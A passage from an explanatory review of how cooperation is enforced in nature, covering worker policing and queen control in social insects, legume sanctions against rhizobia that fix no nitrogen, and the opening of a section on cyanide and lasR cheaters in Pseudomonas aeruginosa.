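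If this reasoning is right, workers should produce few males in species whose queens mate with many males, and more in species whose queens mate once. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested this with genetic data from 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. For each species they subtracted a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons from her relatedness to other workers' sons. The difference is +0.125 when a colony's workers have one father and −0.1 when they have ten. They then checked whether workers produced a larger share of males where the difference was larger, allowing for similarities between species due to shared ancestry.

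They found no significant relationship, and the trend was slightly opposite to the prediction. In 43 species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, so on relatedness alone they should have tolerated each other's eggs. Yet in 30 of those species, workers produced less than 10% of the males.

Two years later, in *The American Naturalist*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks published a comparison of 109 species that supported the prediction. Ratnieks reproduces its main results:

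| | Workers more related to the queen's sons | Workers not more related to the queen's sons |
|---|---|---|
| Species in which workers police | 7 of 7 | 7 of 34 |
| Species in which the queen polices | 0 of 4 | 30 of 34 |
| Average share of males that are workers' sons | 0.14% (15 species) | 14% (75 species) |

These relationships for policing by workers and for the share of workers' sons held after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry.

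The two studies most likely disagree because they chose different species. Workers should prefer the queen's sons in only seven of Hammond and Keller's 50 species, and some of those seven were close relatives of each other. When Hammond and Keller sorted species simply by which sons workers should prefer, they had only three independent evolutionary comparisons. They calculated that their main analysis would probably have detected a large effect, but it was more likely to miss a moderate one. Wenseleers and Ratnieks's data on males included 15 species in which workers should prefer the queen's sons. They also used records of policing itself, whereas Hammond and Keller could infer policing only from which females had produced the surviving males.

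The larger study is more convincing on whether relatedness matters, but it doesn't show that relatedness is the whole explanation. In its data, workers police in seven species where relatedness gives them no reason to, and workers' sons make up only 14% of males on average in species where relatedness should lead workers to favor them. Hammond and Keller also suspected that early examples of policing came mostly from species whose queens mate with several males because researchers expected to find it there.

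Comparisons within a species avoid some of these problems, because the colonies are alike in most other ways. In the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica*, workers police in colonies whose queen has mated several times but not in those whose queen has mated once, as the relatedness explanation predicts. But Hammond and Keller list four ant species in which relatedness doesn't predict whether males are the sons of workers or of the queen. In three of those species, workers do adjust the ratio of males to females according to relatedness, so they seem able to detect it but don't use it to decide whose sons to raise.

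### Policing for the good of the colony

Hammond and Keller preferred the explanation that workers police each other because it makes the colony more productive. Workers that compete to breed spend time laying and fighting when they could be gathering food. They may lay more eggs than the colony can rear. They may also mistake the queen's female eggs for male ones and replace them with their own eggs.

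Even small savings could make policing worthwhile. If all the workers have the same father, a worker loses 0.125 in relatedness each time one of the queen's sons replaces a sister's son. Her relatedness to a sister is 0.75, six times that loss, so policing would break even if it let the colony raise one extra young queen for every six of the workers' sons it destroyed.

The European hornet fits this explanation. Its queens mate once, yet its workers police each other and the queen produces all the males. Hammond and Keller argue that policing probably existed in the common ancestor of hornets and their closest wasp relatives, and that *Dolichovespula* wasps later lost some of it. Policing also occurs in at least one clonal ant species, where a preference for closer relatives can't be the reason because all clones are equally related.

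The efficiency explanation has less direct evidence than these cases suggest. Hammond and Keller didn't measure how much output colonies lose when workers breed. They inferred that the losses matter from the failure of relatedness to explain their data, and the larger comparison has since weakened that argument. Efficiency remains the more plausible explanation for species such as the hornet, while honeybee workers could benefit through both efficiency and relatedness.

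Workers in some species may police each other for two other reasons. Foster and Ratnieks (2001) connected policing with a conflict over the ratio of males to females. When the queen has mated once, workers are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers, so they benefit if the colony raises fewer males. Worker-laid eggs are all male, and destroying a male as an egg wastes little food. In other species, the workers that eat eggs also lay their own, so they may be removing competitors.

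### Does policing discourage workers from laying?

Relatedness alone can't explain why so few honeybee workers lay eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate how many would do so if nobody policed. Suppose that e workers lay eggs and do no work, while the other w workers do everything else. One more layer would produce about 1/e of the colony's males, but the colony would lose about 1/w of its output. Laying stops being worthwhile when the fraction of workers that lay reaches:

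e / (e + w) = (r_s − r_m) / (r_f + r_s)

Here r_s is a worker's relatedness to her sons, r_f to her sisters and r_m to the average male in the colony. These values also take account of how much males and females contribute to future generations. If workers produced nearly all the males, a son would count as 1, and a sister or another worker's son would count as r, the relatedness between workers. The fraction then simplifies to:

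(1 − r) / (1 + r)

If all the workers in a colony have the same father, their relatedness (r) is 0.75 and 14% of them should lay eggs. The predicted share rises to 33% with two fathers and 54% with ten. In actual honeybee colonies with a queen, between 0.01% and 0.1% of workers lay.

When a honeybee colony loses its queen and can't replace her, policing stops and the workers raise a last batch of males before the colony dies. About 40% of workers then lay eggs, up from under 0.1% and fairly close to the predicted 54%. This rise can't all be due to the end of policing, because a dying colony also has little future for workers to protect, so they lose less by neglecting their work.

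Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared nine wasp species and the honeybee. They estimated how effectively each species killed worker-laid eggs and what proportion of its workers laid, and found that fewer workers laid in species where this policing was more effective. In species with more closely related workers, fewer workers laid when the colony had no queen, as Hamilton's rule predicts, but more laid when it had one. Relatedness encourages restraint, but in these species close relatives also police less effectively, and in colonies with a queen the weaker policing had the larger effect.

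Ten species, most of them closely related wasps, is a small sample, and the correlation could arise because some other trait affects both policing and laying. Effective policing also doesn't always make cheating rare. In the tree wasp, one of the species Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared, workers lay about half of the male eggs, and other workers or the queen destroy almost all of the worker-laid eggs (Falk, Broad and colleagues, 2022, *The genome sequence of the tree wasp, Dolichovespula sylvestris Scopoli, 1763*). This doesn't contradict the comparison, because a few very active layers could account for many of those eggs, but it shows that the share of workers that cheat can differ greatly from the amount of cheating.

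Egg-eating removes eggs after they are laid, so it discourages laying only over many generations, as selection favours workers that don't waste effort on eggs that will be eaten. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) use this reasoning to explain why very few workers in many species try to reproduce. Workers still begin laying when the queen is gone. Attacks on a laying worker can discourage laying within her lifetime, because they can make her ovaries shrink.

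In some ant species, workers have lost the ability to lay eggs altogether. Turner and colleagues estimate that complete sterility evolved about 17 separate times, usually after workers could no longer mate but could still produce males. Their results suggest that larger colonies favoured this change. Policing may have contributed by making workers' ovaries useless in normal colonies, but the three possible causes they examined were colony size, the number of queens and the number of mates.

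### Controlling who becomes a queen

Workers also stop other females from breeding by controlling what those females eat as larvae. A female honeybee larva can develop into a queen or a worker. Workers raise future queens in large cells on royal jelly, and they give larvae in ordinary cells too little food to become queens. Only about one female in 10,000 becomes a queen. Ratnieks and Wenseleers estimate that 56% would if larvae controlled their own development, because a larva is more closely related to her own offspring than to her sisters' offspring.

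In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, workers can't use food to control which larvae become queens, because queens and workers are the same size and grow in identical sealed cells. Queens of these bees mate once, so the same calculation predicts that 20% of females should become queens, and up to 20% do. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year. Workers kill the surplus queens, which can't work or start a colony alone.

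*Melipona* colonies provide some of the best evidence that enforcement keeps honeybee females working, because *Melipona* workers are close relatives and still can't prevent the waste of raising rivals and then destroying them. Honeybees avoid this waste by acting earlier, withholding food before a larva becomes a rival.

### Is egg-eating really policing?

Pirk and colleagues proposed in 2004 that honeybee workers remove each other's eggs for hygiene, as they do dead larvae, because the eggs are not viable. Ratnieks and Wenseleers give two arguments against this. When experimenters put dead queen-laid eggs into colonies, workers didn't remove them as they remove worker-laid eggs, so they must be responding to something other than whether an egg is alive. And in most species, colonies without a queen can raise a large batch of workers' sons, which would be impossible if worker-laid eggs rarely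 hatched.

The test with dead eggs is the stronger evidence against this objection. Worker-laid eggs could still hatch somewhat less often than queen-laid eggs, though measurements in honeybees are inconsistent. In the common wasp, 68% of worker-laid eggs hatch, compared with 82% of queen-laid eggs. A difference of that size would slightly reduce the number of workers' sons but couldn't nearly eliminate them.

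Workers of the carpenter ant *C. floridanus* police only at some stages of a colony's life. In 2010, Moore and Liebig gave workers from 15 colonies eggs from different sources and counted how many remained after 24 hours. In colonies of 60 to 80 workers, a median of 90% of worker-laid eggs survived. In colonies of more than 1,000 workers, none survived in any of the 15 trials.

Relatedness doesn't change as a colony grows, so it can't explain this difference. A simple version of the efficiency explanation can't either, because losing a worker's labour does the most damage when a colony is small, so policing should be strongest in young colonies. Moore and Liebig suggest that young colonies don't need policing because each worker's labour matters so much to the colony's survival that workers gain nothing by laying eggs. Workers in these colonies have undeveloped ovaries.

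They also suggest that workers in young colonies lack the information they would need to police. A young queen lays few eggs, and those eggs carry so little of her chemical signal that they closely resemble worker-laid ones. A worker that ate every egg without the signal would eat the queen's eggs too. Workers from small colonies attacked ants from other colonies in 29 of 30 trials, so a poor sense of smell does not explain the lack of policing. Both suggestions may be right, and neither casts doubt on policing in large colonies. But a colony may lack policing because its workers have no reason to cheat.

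A later experiment on the same species suggests that egg-eating is partly a general response to unfamiliar eggs. Moore and Liebig (2024), in *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, formed groups of 350 workers without a queen. Three times a week, some groups received queen-laid eggs, some received worker-laid eggs and some received none. The researchers then tested samples of workers from each group. This table gives the percentage of worker-laid eggs that survived 24 hours with them:

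| Eggs the group had received | At the start | After nine weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Queen-laid | 4% | 24% |
| Worker-laid | 4% | 77% |
| None | 0% | 18% |

Ant workers that kept meeting worker-laid eggs learned to accept them, and ants also learned to accept eggs from a different species. Workers accepted most eggs with the strong signal of a mature queen from the start, whatever eggs they had met before. In another test, workers that had never met eggs as adults rejected worker-laid eggs only after experience with queen-laid ones. The ants therefore seem to recognise the queen's signal innately and learn which other eggs are normal.

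This complicates the idea that egg-eating evolved specifically to stop cheaters, because rejecting unfamiliar eggs also protects a colony from outsiders. Either way, the effect on cheaters is the same. But if worker-laid eggs became common enough for workers to get used to them, policing could fail just when the colony most needed it. The experiment doesn't show that this happens in normal colonies, because the groups had no queen and the ones that changed most received only worker-laid eggs. Moore and Liebig also left out 16 colonies that didn't show the usual discrimination at the start, so workers vary more than the table suggests.

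### How cheaters get past the police

Policing gives an advantage to any worker whose eggs other workers can't distinguish from the queen's. In rare honeybee colonies that biologists call anarchistic, workers raise many of each other's sons even though a queen is present. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that workers in these colonies can lay eggs that other workers don't remove, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble the queen's.

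Other cheaters breed where policing has stopped. Workers of two Asian honeybees, *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana*, enter unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and lay eggs there. These colonies have stopped policing so that they can raise their last males. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, the queen, which ends her policing.

Female larvae can evade control too. In several stingless bee species, workers raise queens in large cells, but some larvae in the smaller worker cells develop into miniature queens. These dwarfs make up 86% of the queens that *Schwarziana quadripunctata* produces, but only 22% of the queens that head colonies. A normal queen is about 20 times as likely as a dwarf to head a colony. Only 0.6% of the female larvae in worker cells become dwarf queens, probably because dwarfs so seldom succeed.

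Workers of the Cape honeybee of South Africa enter colonies of another subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, and lay eggs there. The host workers don't remove these eggs, so several can accumulate in one cell. Unlike nearly all other honeybee workers, Cape workers can produce daughters from unfertilised eggs, so they can multiply without a queen. Relatedness gives them no reason to hold back in these colonies because they harm only strangers, whereas an anarchistic worker harms her own relatives if her cheating weakens the colony.

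## How legumes cut off bacteria that fix no nitrogen

Rhizobia, like Cape honeybee workers in a foreign colony, aren't related to the host they live on. But a legume supplies its rhizobia with food, which gives it a means of control that a honeybee colony lacks over an intruder. Experiments over more than 20 years show that legumes feed productive nodules better than unproductive ones. It is less certain how much this reduces the reproduction of poor strains, or whether it evolved to stop cheating.

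### Carbon for nitrogen

A rhizobium enters a young root, and the plant builds a nodule around its descendants. Many of these become bacteroids, which exchange fixed nitrogen for the plant's carbon. When the nodule ages and breaks down, living bacteria return to the soil, where they can infect other roots. A strain's fitness therefore depends on how many bacteria leave its nodules and how well they survive afterwards.

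Soybean bacteroids can start dividing again, but pea bacteroids swell and permanently lose the ability to reproduce. In pea, only the undifferentiated bacteria beside them, which never fixed nitrogen, can leave descendants. Pea bacteroids are a little like sterile worker ants, except that the bacteria they help reproduce are usually their own clones.

Rhizobia fix far more nitrogen than they need, which takes energy they could use to reproduce. If one strain occupied the whole plant, it would get some of that energy back, because a well-nourished plant can supply more carbon. But strains that share a plant face the same problem as the cells in the ten-cell game. A strain with a tenth of the nodules uses its own energy to fix nitrogen, while nine tenths of any extra carbon goes to its competitors.

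In 2002, West, Kiers and colleagues used mathematical models to test two explanations for why rhizobia fix nitrogen. A healthier plant might release more nutrients to related rhizobia in the nearby soil, or it might grow bigger and have more carbon for all its nodules. Neither benefit favoured much nitrogen fixation in the models. Selection favoured it only if the plant sent more resources to the nodules that fixed more nitrogen, or kept those nodules alive for longer. R. Ford Denison, one of the four researchers, had set out this idea, known as legume sanctions, in 2000.

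A simple calculation shows how strong a sanction must be. Suppose fixing nitrogen uses a fraction f of the carbon a nodule receives, and the plant reduces the supply to a nodule that fixes nothing by a fraction s. For every unit of carbon that a good nodule receives, a cooperator keeps 1 − f for its own growth. The non-fixer receives only 1 − s but keeps all of it. Cheating therefore fails when:

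s > f

If a plant normally supplies each nodule with 1 unit of carbon, and fixing nitrogen uses 30% of it, a cooperator has 0.7 units left. If the plant halves the supply to nodules that fix no nitrogen, a cheater has only 0.5.

### Replacing nitrogen with argon

Toby Kiers and three colleagues published the first experimental test of sanctions in *Nature* in 2003. They used a single good strain of soybean rhizobia, because a naturally poor strain may differ from a good one in many ways besides nitrogen fixation. They forced some of the bacteria to stop fixing nitrogen by replacing air with a mixture of 80% argon and 20% oxygen, which contained only about 0.03% nitrogen.

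Nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, works at half its maximum speed when the gas around it is about 3% nitrogen. At N percent nitrogen, it works at roughly N/(N + 3) of its maximum speed, which is 96% in the control mixture of 80% nitrogen and 1% in the argon mixture. The treatment therefore stopped about 99% of fixation.

The researchers made the comparison at three scales:

| What received argon | What it was compared with | Replicates | Duration |
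|---|---|---|---|
| A plant's whole root system | Another plant in the nitrogen mixture | 11 pairs | About three months |
| Half of a plant's roots | The other half | 12 plants | Five weeks |
| One nodule | A nodule of equal size on the same plant | 6 experiments | Ten days |

At every scale, nodules that fixed nitrogen ended up with more rhizobia. Stopping fixation reduced the bacteria's reproductive success by about half. Roots that had fixed nitrogen released about twice as many rhizobia into the surrounding sand or water, and those rhizobia survived better over five months in sand. When fixing and non-fixing nodules grew on the same plant, the fixing nodules were heavier.

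The plant seems to have restricted the bacteria's oxygen. Rhizobia need oxygen to release energy from carbon compounds, and the plant controls how quickly oxygen passes through a barrier around the nodule's interior. Nodules contain leghaemoglobin, a pink protein that binds oxygen, so the researchers could measure the oxygen inside a living nodule by shining light through it. Within 48 hours, nodules in argon had less oxygen inside and their barriers let less through. If the plant had mainly cut off sugar, the bacteria would have respired less and oxygen should have built up.

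The argon probably didn't harm the bacteria directly by depriving them of nitrogen. Kiers and her colleagues calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have supplied enough nitrogen for the bacteroids to quadruple in the ten-day experiment, and nodules also receive nitrogen from the rest of the plant.

A more serious limitation of the experiment is that the bacteria in argon may have received a cheater's penalty without saving the energy a cheater would. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do less-expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* that nitrogenase keeps using energy when there is no nitrogen, producing hydrogen instead. If a real cheater saved 30% of its carbon, the same penalty would leave it with about 71% of a cooperator's fitness (0.5/0.7), rather than the 50% the experiment suggests.

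### Can the plant choose its bacteria?

Legumes screen the bacteria that enter their roots. A plant could avoid feeding useless nodules by keeping poor strains out, which is called partner choice. Walker, Lagunas and Gifford (2020), in *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, describe how roots short of nitrogen release compounds called flavonoids, which switch on genes in suitable rhizobia. The bacteria then release signalling molecules called Nod factors. If these fit the receptors on the root, a root hair curls around the bacteria and they enter through a thin tube. Many species fail at one of these steps.

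This screening tests whether a bacterium produces the right signals. The genes for signalling are separate from those for nitrogen fixation, so a strain can lose the ability to fix nitrogen and still produce the signals. Fixation begins only after the nodule has formed, so the plant cannot test for it earlier.

Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, tested whether peas could detect a non-fixing strain. To make one, they disabled a single gene needed for nitrogenase and left the strain otherwise unchanged. They also added marker genes so that staining turned one strain's nodules blue and the other's magenta. Then they gave peas the fixing and non-fixing strains in ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1. Each strain's share of the nodules matched its share of the mixture almost exactly. The regression slope was 0.99, where a slope of 1 would be expected if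 the peas did not discriminate.

The peas did discriminate once the nodules had formed. After three weeks, the average fixing nodule had an area of 1.20 mm², while non-fixing nodules were less than half that size. Westhoek and colleagues argue that partner choice would fail in the long term. A mutation in any of several genes can stop nitrogen fixation, and the plant would need a new way to recognise each kind of mutant. Bacteria also go through many more generations than plants, so new mutants would appear faster than plants could evolve ways to recognise them. A plant that responds to the nitrogen it receives doesn't need to recognise the mutation.

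*Lotus japonicus*, a small legume that biologists use as a model species, may be an exception. In *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti*, Quides, Stomackin and colleagues (2017) gave the plant equal numbers of a normal strain and a mutant that fixes less nitrogen. The normal strain was present in 13 of 16 nodules after four weeks and in all ten nodules tested after seven. The samples are small, and including nodules that contained both strains makes the normal strain's success look slightly greater. Quides and colleagues suggest that the plant aborted some nodules before the count. If so, it sanctioned the mutant very early rather than choosing between the strains at infection.

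### Sanctions depend on the alternatives

A plant that cuts off every mediocre nodule could be starved of nitrogen if it has no better ones. In 2021, Westhoek and others reported that peas avoid this problem through what biologists call conditional sanctioning. The team paired a strain that fixes nitrogen at an intermediate rate with either a better strain or one that fixes none. Peas reduced the carbon supply to the intermediate strain's nodules when the better strain was on the same plant, but not when the non-fixing strain was.

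Suppose a plant has 100 nodules and needs 60 units of nitrogen. A good nodule supplies 1 unit and a mediocre one 0.43. If 90 nodules are good, the plant can do without the ten mediocre ones. But if only ten are good, all 100 together supply 48.7 units, and losing any of them would increase the shortage.

In *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, Underwood and Poole (2026) examined how this comparison works. In one experiment, they varied the ratio of a good strain to an intermediate one from 1:9 to 9:1. The more nodules the intermediate strain occupied, the larger its nodules grew, and when it occupied most of them, they were nearly as large as the good strain's. The good strain's nodules were about the same size whatever its share.

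They also tested whether a poor strain could escape sanctions by occupying nodules far from those of a better strain. They cut each seedling's main root so that it grew side roots, then divided these between two pots. Some plants had the good strain in one pot and the intermediate strain in the other, while the rest had both strains in both pots. The intermediate strain's nodules were much smaller than the good strain's in both arrangements, and separating the strains made no detectable difference. The plant's response must therefore use information from the whole root system.

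Peas can also distinguish between strains that are fairly similar. Underwood and Poole compared three strains in pairs and measured whether each one's nodules were smaller than on plants that carried it alone:

| Nitrogen fixed, compared with the best strain | Smaller nodules when paired with | No clear change when paired with |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Neither strain | The 67% and 43% strains |
| 67% | The 100% strain | The 43% strain |
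| 43% | The 100% and 67% strains | – |

Underwood and Poole suggest that the plant might compare each nodule's output with a threshold, rather than directly with the output of other nodules. The threshold would depend on the plant's overall supply of nitrogen and carbon, so good nodules would raise it by adding to that supply. Nobody has yet identified the signal, although the plant hormone abscisic acid is one candidate.

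Conditional sanctions protect the plant from starvation, but they help poor strains that are already common. A poor strain that arrives in small numbers among good strains gets small nodules and should stay rare. If it already dominates the soil, it gets nearly full-sized nodules. Carpenter ant workers showed a similar weakness when they learned to accept worker-laid eggs they often encountered.

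A common poor strain could then spread further if it saves enough energy. Suppose again that full fixation uses 30% of a nodule's carbon, and that a strain fixing 43% as much nitrogen uses 43% as much carbon to do it. The poor strain keeps 87% of its carbon, compared with 70% for the good one, so the plant must give it at least 20% less carbon to prevent it from having an advantage. Underwood and Poole didn't measure how much energy their strains saved or how many bacteria survived, so their results show how a poor strain could persist but not that it would outcompete a good one. They think the same effect could stop a good strain from establishing when farmers add it to soil already full of poor ones.

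### Sheltering in a mixed nodule

A nodule usually grows from a single bacterium, but sometimes two strains enter together. If only one of them fixes nitrogen, the other might be able to take the plant's carbon without supplying any nitrogen itself.

Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, tested whether peas can punish a non-fixing strain without harming a nitrogen-fixing strain in the same nodule. They labelled the two strains with different fluorescent proteins and examined 21 nodules that contained both. Each infected plant cell holds only one strain, so the plant could in principle shut down cells individually, but it didn't appear to do so. The two strains had similar numbers of bacteroids, and when a nodule began to break down, plant cells containing either strain burst open.

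The plant treated a mixed nodule as a single nodule of middling quality. Mixed nodules had fewer bacteroids than nodules with only the nitrogen-fixing strain, but more than nodules with only the non-fixer. Underwood and colleagues conclude that sharing a nodule is not an especially good way for a non-fixer to avoid sanctions, because the plant sanctions the whole nodule when the non-fixer takes up much of it.

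A non-fixing strain may still benefit from sharing a nodule with a good one. In the same study, mixed nodules contained more undifferentiated bacteria of the non-fixing strain than of the good strain, and in peas only undifferentiated bacteria can reproduce. The good strain also bears part of the penalty for its neighbour's failure to fix nitrogen.

By the earlier figures, a cooperator with its own nodule keeps 0.7 units of carbon, and a non-fixer with its own nodule keeps 0.5. If the two share a nodule equally and the plant cuts the nodule's carbon by 25% instead of 50%, the non-fixer keeps 0.75 units for each unit it would have received without the cut, which is more than the cooperator keeps in its own nodule. But averaged over all its nodules, the non-fixer does better than the cooperator only if it shares more than 80% of them.

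Mixed nodules don't seem to be that common. Westhoek and colleagues found that they made up about 2% of the nodules on their peas, and Underwood and colleagues cite rates above 20% elsewhere. The 2017 experiment fitted a simple model of chance encounters:

F = pqε

Roughly F/q, or pε, of the cheater's nodules are mixed, where F is the fraction of all nodules that are mixed, p and q are the proportions of the cooperator and the cheater in the soil, and ε is the chance that two bacteria enter the same nodule. That fraction is highest when the cheater is rare. Averaged over the three ratios in the experiment, the 2% figure implies an ε of about 15%, so a rare cheater might share about one nodule in seven. Sharing would raise its average from 0.5 units to about 0.54, well short of the cooperator's 0.7. Denser populations of rhizobia produce more mixed nodules and would shelter cheaters more.

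Other legumes may be able to target individual cells. Underwood and colleagues cite experiments on *Mimosa pudica*, *Lotus japonicus* and the wildflower *Acmispon strigosus* in which cells that held a poor strain broke down early. Bacteroids in these plants can reproduce, so killing them reduces the strain's fitness directly. In peas, the same response would mostly kill bacteria that can't reproduce anyway. This difference doesn't fully explain which legumes target individual cells, because soybean bacteroids can reproduce too, yet a study of mixed soybean nodules found no clear metabolic difference between cells with fixing and non-fixing bacteria.

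### Mediocre strains and cheap nitrogen

A plant can easily distinguish strains that fix no nitrogen from good ones. A strain that fixes slightly less than its competitors may be a greater threat, because the plant needs it when nitrogen is scarce and is less likely to detect the difference. But such a strain also saves less energy, so a smaller sanction would be enough to stop it.

Oono and colleagues studied a strain of bean rhizobia that diverts some of its carbon into PHB, a fatty substance that it stores and that can help it survive and reproduce later. They compared it with a mutant that makes no PHB and fixes more nitrogen for the carbon it uses. The normal strain is therefore the mediocre partner here, and it gains something specific by holding back. The researchers grew the two strains on separate halves of the same plant's roots and gave some plants nitrate, a form of nitrogen that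 roots can absorb directly:

| Nitrate in the water | Mediocre strain's nodules | Efficient strain's nodules | PHB per cell of the mediocre strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 mg | 4.3 mg | 0.17 pg |
| 5 millimoles per litre | 1.6 mg | 1.9 mg | 0.08 pg |

Nitrate shrank both strains' nodules and narrowed the size difference between them. This suggests that fertiliser weakens sanctions against mediocre strains, although the drop in PHB might cancel out any advantage they gain. However, the size difference was only marginally significant even without nitrate (P = 0.08), so the experiment doesn't clearly show a sanction for nitrate to weaken. The mutant also formed nodules more slowly, which complicates the comparison. Oono and colleagues note that in an earlier soybean experiment with altered gas mixtures, nitrate shrank good and poor nodules by the same proportion.

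In 2002, West and colleagues used models to predict that soil nitrogen would have little effect on how much nitrogen rhizobia evolve to fix. Their prediction assumes that fertilised plants still discriminate against moderately poor strains, but it is uncertain whether they do.

Field results also conflict. Weese and colleagues reported in 2015 that long-term addition of nitrogen may leave a smaller share of beneficial rhizobia in the soil. Oono and colleagues note that this could happen even if each plant treats its nodules as before, because fertilised land has fewer legumes to select good strains. Schmidt, Weese and Lau found that differences in crop management had little effect on the partnership, though the soils also differed in structure and organic matter.

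Plant breeding may have weakened sanctions too, since breeders usually select crops in fertilised soil. In 2007, Kiers and colleagues compared six soybean varieties from about 60 years of breeding. When the plants received a mixture of effective and ineffective rhizobia, the older varieties as a group maintained seed production better than the newer ones. Seed production is an indirect measure of sanctions, because a variety could tolerate ineffective strains well without reducing those strains' reproduction.

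### Punishment or ordinary feeding?

A plant that starves useless nodules may be sending its resources where they benefit it most. Glen Weyl and colleagues argued in 2010 that the published data on legumes could be explained without punishment that evolved to stop cheating. A productive partner makes its host healthier, the healthier host supplies more food, and this feedback could be enough to favour cooperation.

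Some of the evidence for sanctions can also be explained without them. Quides and colleagues found that *Lotus* plants that grew larger in a growth chamber also had more rhizobia in each nodule, and they concluded that the plant adjusts its sanctions to the amount of nitrogen it receives. But each plant in that analysis carried only one strain. A plant with a good strain would grow better and have more carbon for its nodules even if it could not tell one nodule from another. The split-root and single-nodule experiments are much stronger evidence, because in them the same plant treated good and poor nodules differently.

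The difference between nodules probably arises at least partly because the plant responds to the nitrogen it receives. Fixing nitrogen uses a lot of carbon, so a productive nodule might instead draw in more simply because it consumes more. Underwood and Poole doubt this, because such a plant would also reward a strain that used carbon for its own reproduction and fixed nothing. The argon experiments also give reason for doubt, because if nitrogenase keeps using energy in argon, those nodules should have kept drawing carbon, yet they grew less than their neighbours.

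Some recent evidence suggests that legumes do more than withhold food from these bacteria. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (2025) compared normal nodules on a small relative of alfalfa with those of plants that carried a non-fixing mutant, plants kept in argon and plants given a lot of nitrogen fertiliser. The sanctioned nodules contained less leghaemoglobin and more of the proteins that plants produce to defend against microbes.

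Fertiliser also disrupted nodules that housed normal rhizobia, which hadn't cheated but were no longer needed. Although a defence response looks more like punishment than ordinary feeding does, this result supports the view that the plant is controlling its nitrogen supply, and that cheaters suffer because they don't contribute to it.

Both explanations may be partly right, since a mechanism that evolved to control nutrition could later have changed under pressure from cheaters. The effect on rhizobia is the same either way, but the origin matters for how long sanctions would last if cheaters disappeared. A plant that feeds its most productive nodules benefits even when no strain is cheating, so this response is less likely to be lost than one that only punishes.

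### Do rhizobia gain by fixing less?

Strains that fix little or no nitrogen are common in some soils. They are cheaters only if they gain fitness by fixing less, and Megan Frederickson questioned in 2013 whether biologists had good evidence that they do. A strain may fix little because a mutation has damaged it, or because it is living on the wrong species of plant. Oono and colleagues accept that many strains that fix little nitrogen have defects that reduce their own fitness as well as their host's. Those strains should stay rare without sanctions.

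The strain that stores PHB is a better candidate for a cheater, because it gains a useful reserve from carbon it doesn't spend on nitrogen. Some evidence also suggests that non-fixing mutants do well inside nodules. Underwood and colleagues found that 28 days after infection, pea nodules with only the non-fixing strain contained more undifferentiated bacteria than nodules with only the nitrogen-fixing strain. But in *Lotus*, Quides and colleagues found fewer living rhizobia in the nodules of a non-fixing mutant.

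Researchers also disagree about how much sanctions reduce fitness. *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* (Lepetit and Brouquisse, 2023) cites several studies of soybean and *Medicago* in which mutants that couldn't fix nitrogen did not necessarily reproduce less. One of the soybean studies, which Westhoek and colleagues also discuss, followed nodules for up to five weeks.

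The timing of these measurements may explain part of the disagreement. In the 2021 pea experiments, sanctioned nodules were smaller and received less carbon than other nodules at 28 days, but contained about as many living bacteria. By 56 days, the number of living bacteria in sanctioned nodules had collapsed. Underwood and colleagues found that the undifferentiated bacteria in these nodules were already smaller at 28 days, as starving bacteria tend to be, which was an early sign of the decline. Bacteria that left before the collapse might avoid most of the penalty, and a count at five weeks could miss the collapse.

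Even a full count at the end of the season would not show which strain does better in nature, because rhizobia must also survive in the soil and compete to infect new roots. Westhoek and colleagues propose growing plants with both fixing and non-fixing strains, then growing new plants in the same soil for several generations. If sanctions work as the theory predicts, the non-fixing strain should become rarer with each generation.

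## Whether Pseudomonas bacteria poison their cheaters

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cells growing on protein in a flask have no host to control their food, as a legume does when it starves unproductive rhizobia. Yet lasR mutants, which use the protease their neighbours make, usually stop spreading before they reach half the population. In 2015, microbiologists proposed that the cooperators poison the mutants with cyanide. Researchers at another laboratory tested this in 2019 and found that the mutants resist cyanide as well as the cooperators do. The two sides still disagree, and cheaters also stay rare in some strains that make no cyanide.

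### How lasR mutants spread

*P. aeruginosa* has two linked quorum-sensing circuits, which together control about 300 genes. Each has an enzyme that makes a signal and a receptor that switches on genes when the signal binds to it. In the main circuit, these are LasI and LasR. LasR switches on the genes for the other circuit's enzyme, RhlI, and receptor, RhlR, so a cell that loses LasR normally also stops expressing most of the genes RhlR controls.

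Both receptors help to switch on the genes for proteases. In the standard experiment, researchers grow the bacteria in a broth where casein, a milk protein, is the only source of carbon and energy, and move a small sample to fresh broth every day. A typical transfer dilutes the culture about 80-fold, so the bacteria must double about six times to regain their numbers. The lasR mutants that appear grow poorly alone in this broth but faster than the cooperators when the two are mixed, so they meet the definition of cheaters.

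In most such experiments, the mutants' share rises for a couple of weeks and then levels off at 20% to 40%. In others it keeps rising to 60% or more, until the remaining cooperators can't digest enough casein and the next transfer fails to grow. Dandekar, Chugani and Greenberg reported in *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Metabolic Incentives to Cooperate* (2012) that populations collapse this way when casein is also their only source of nitrogen.

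### The cyanide hypothesis

Hydrogen cyanide stops cells from respiring by blocking cytochrome c oxidase, an enzyme that passes electrons to oxygen. *P. aeruginosa* makes cyanide from the amino acid glycine, using genes that LasR and RhlR switch on. The bacterium can survive its own cyanide partly because it has another oxidase, Cio, that cyanide doesn't block.

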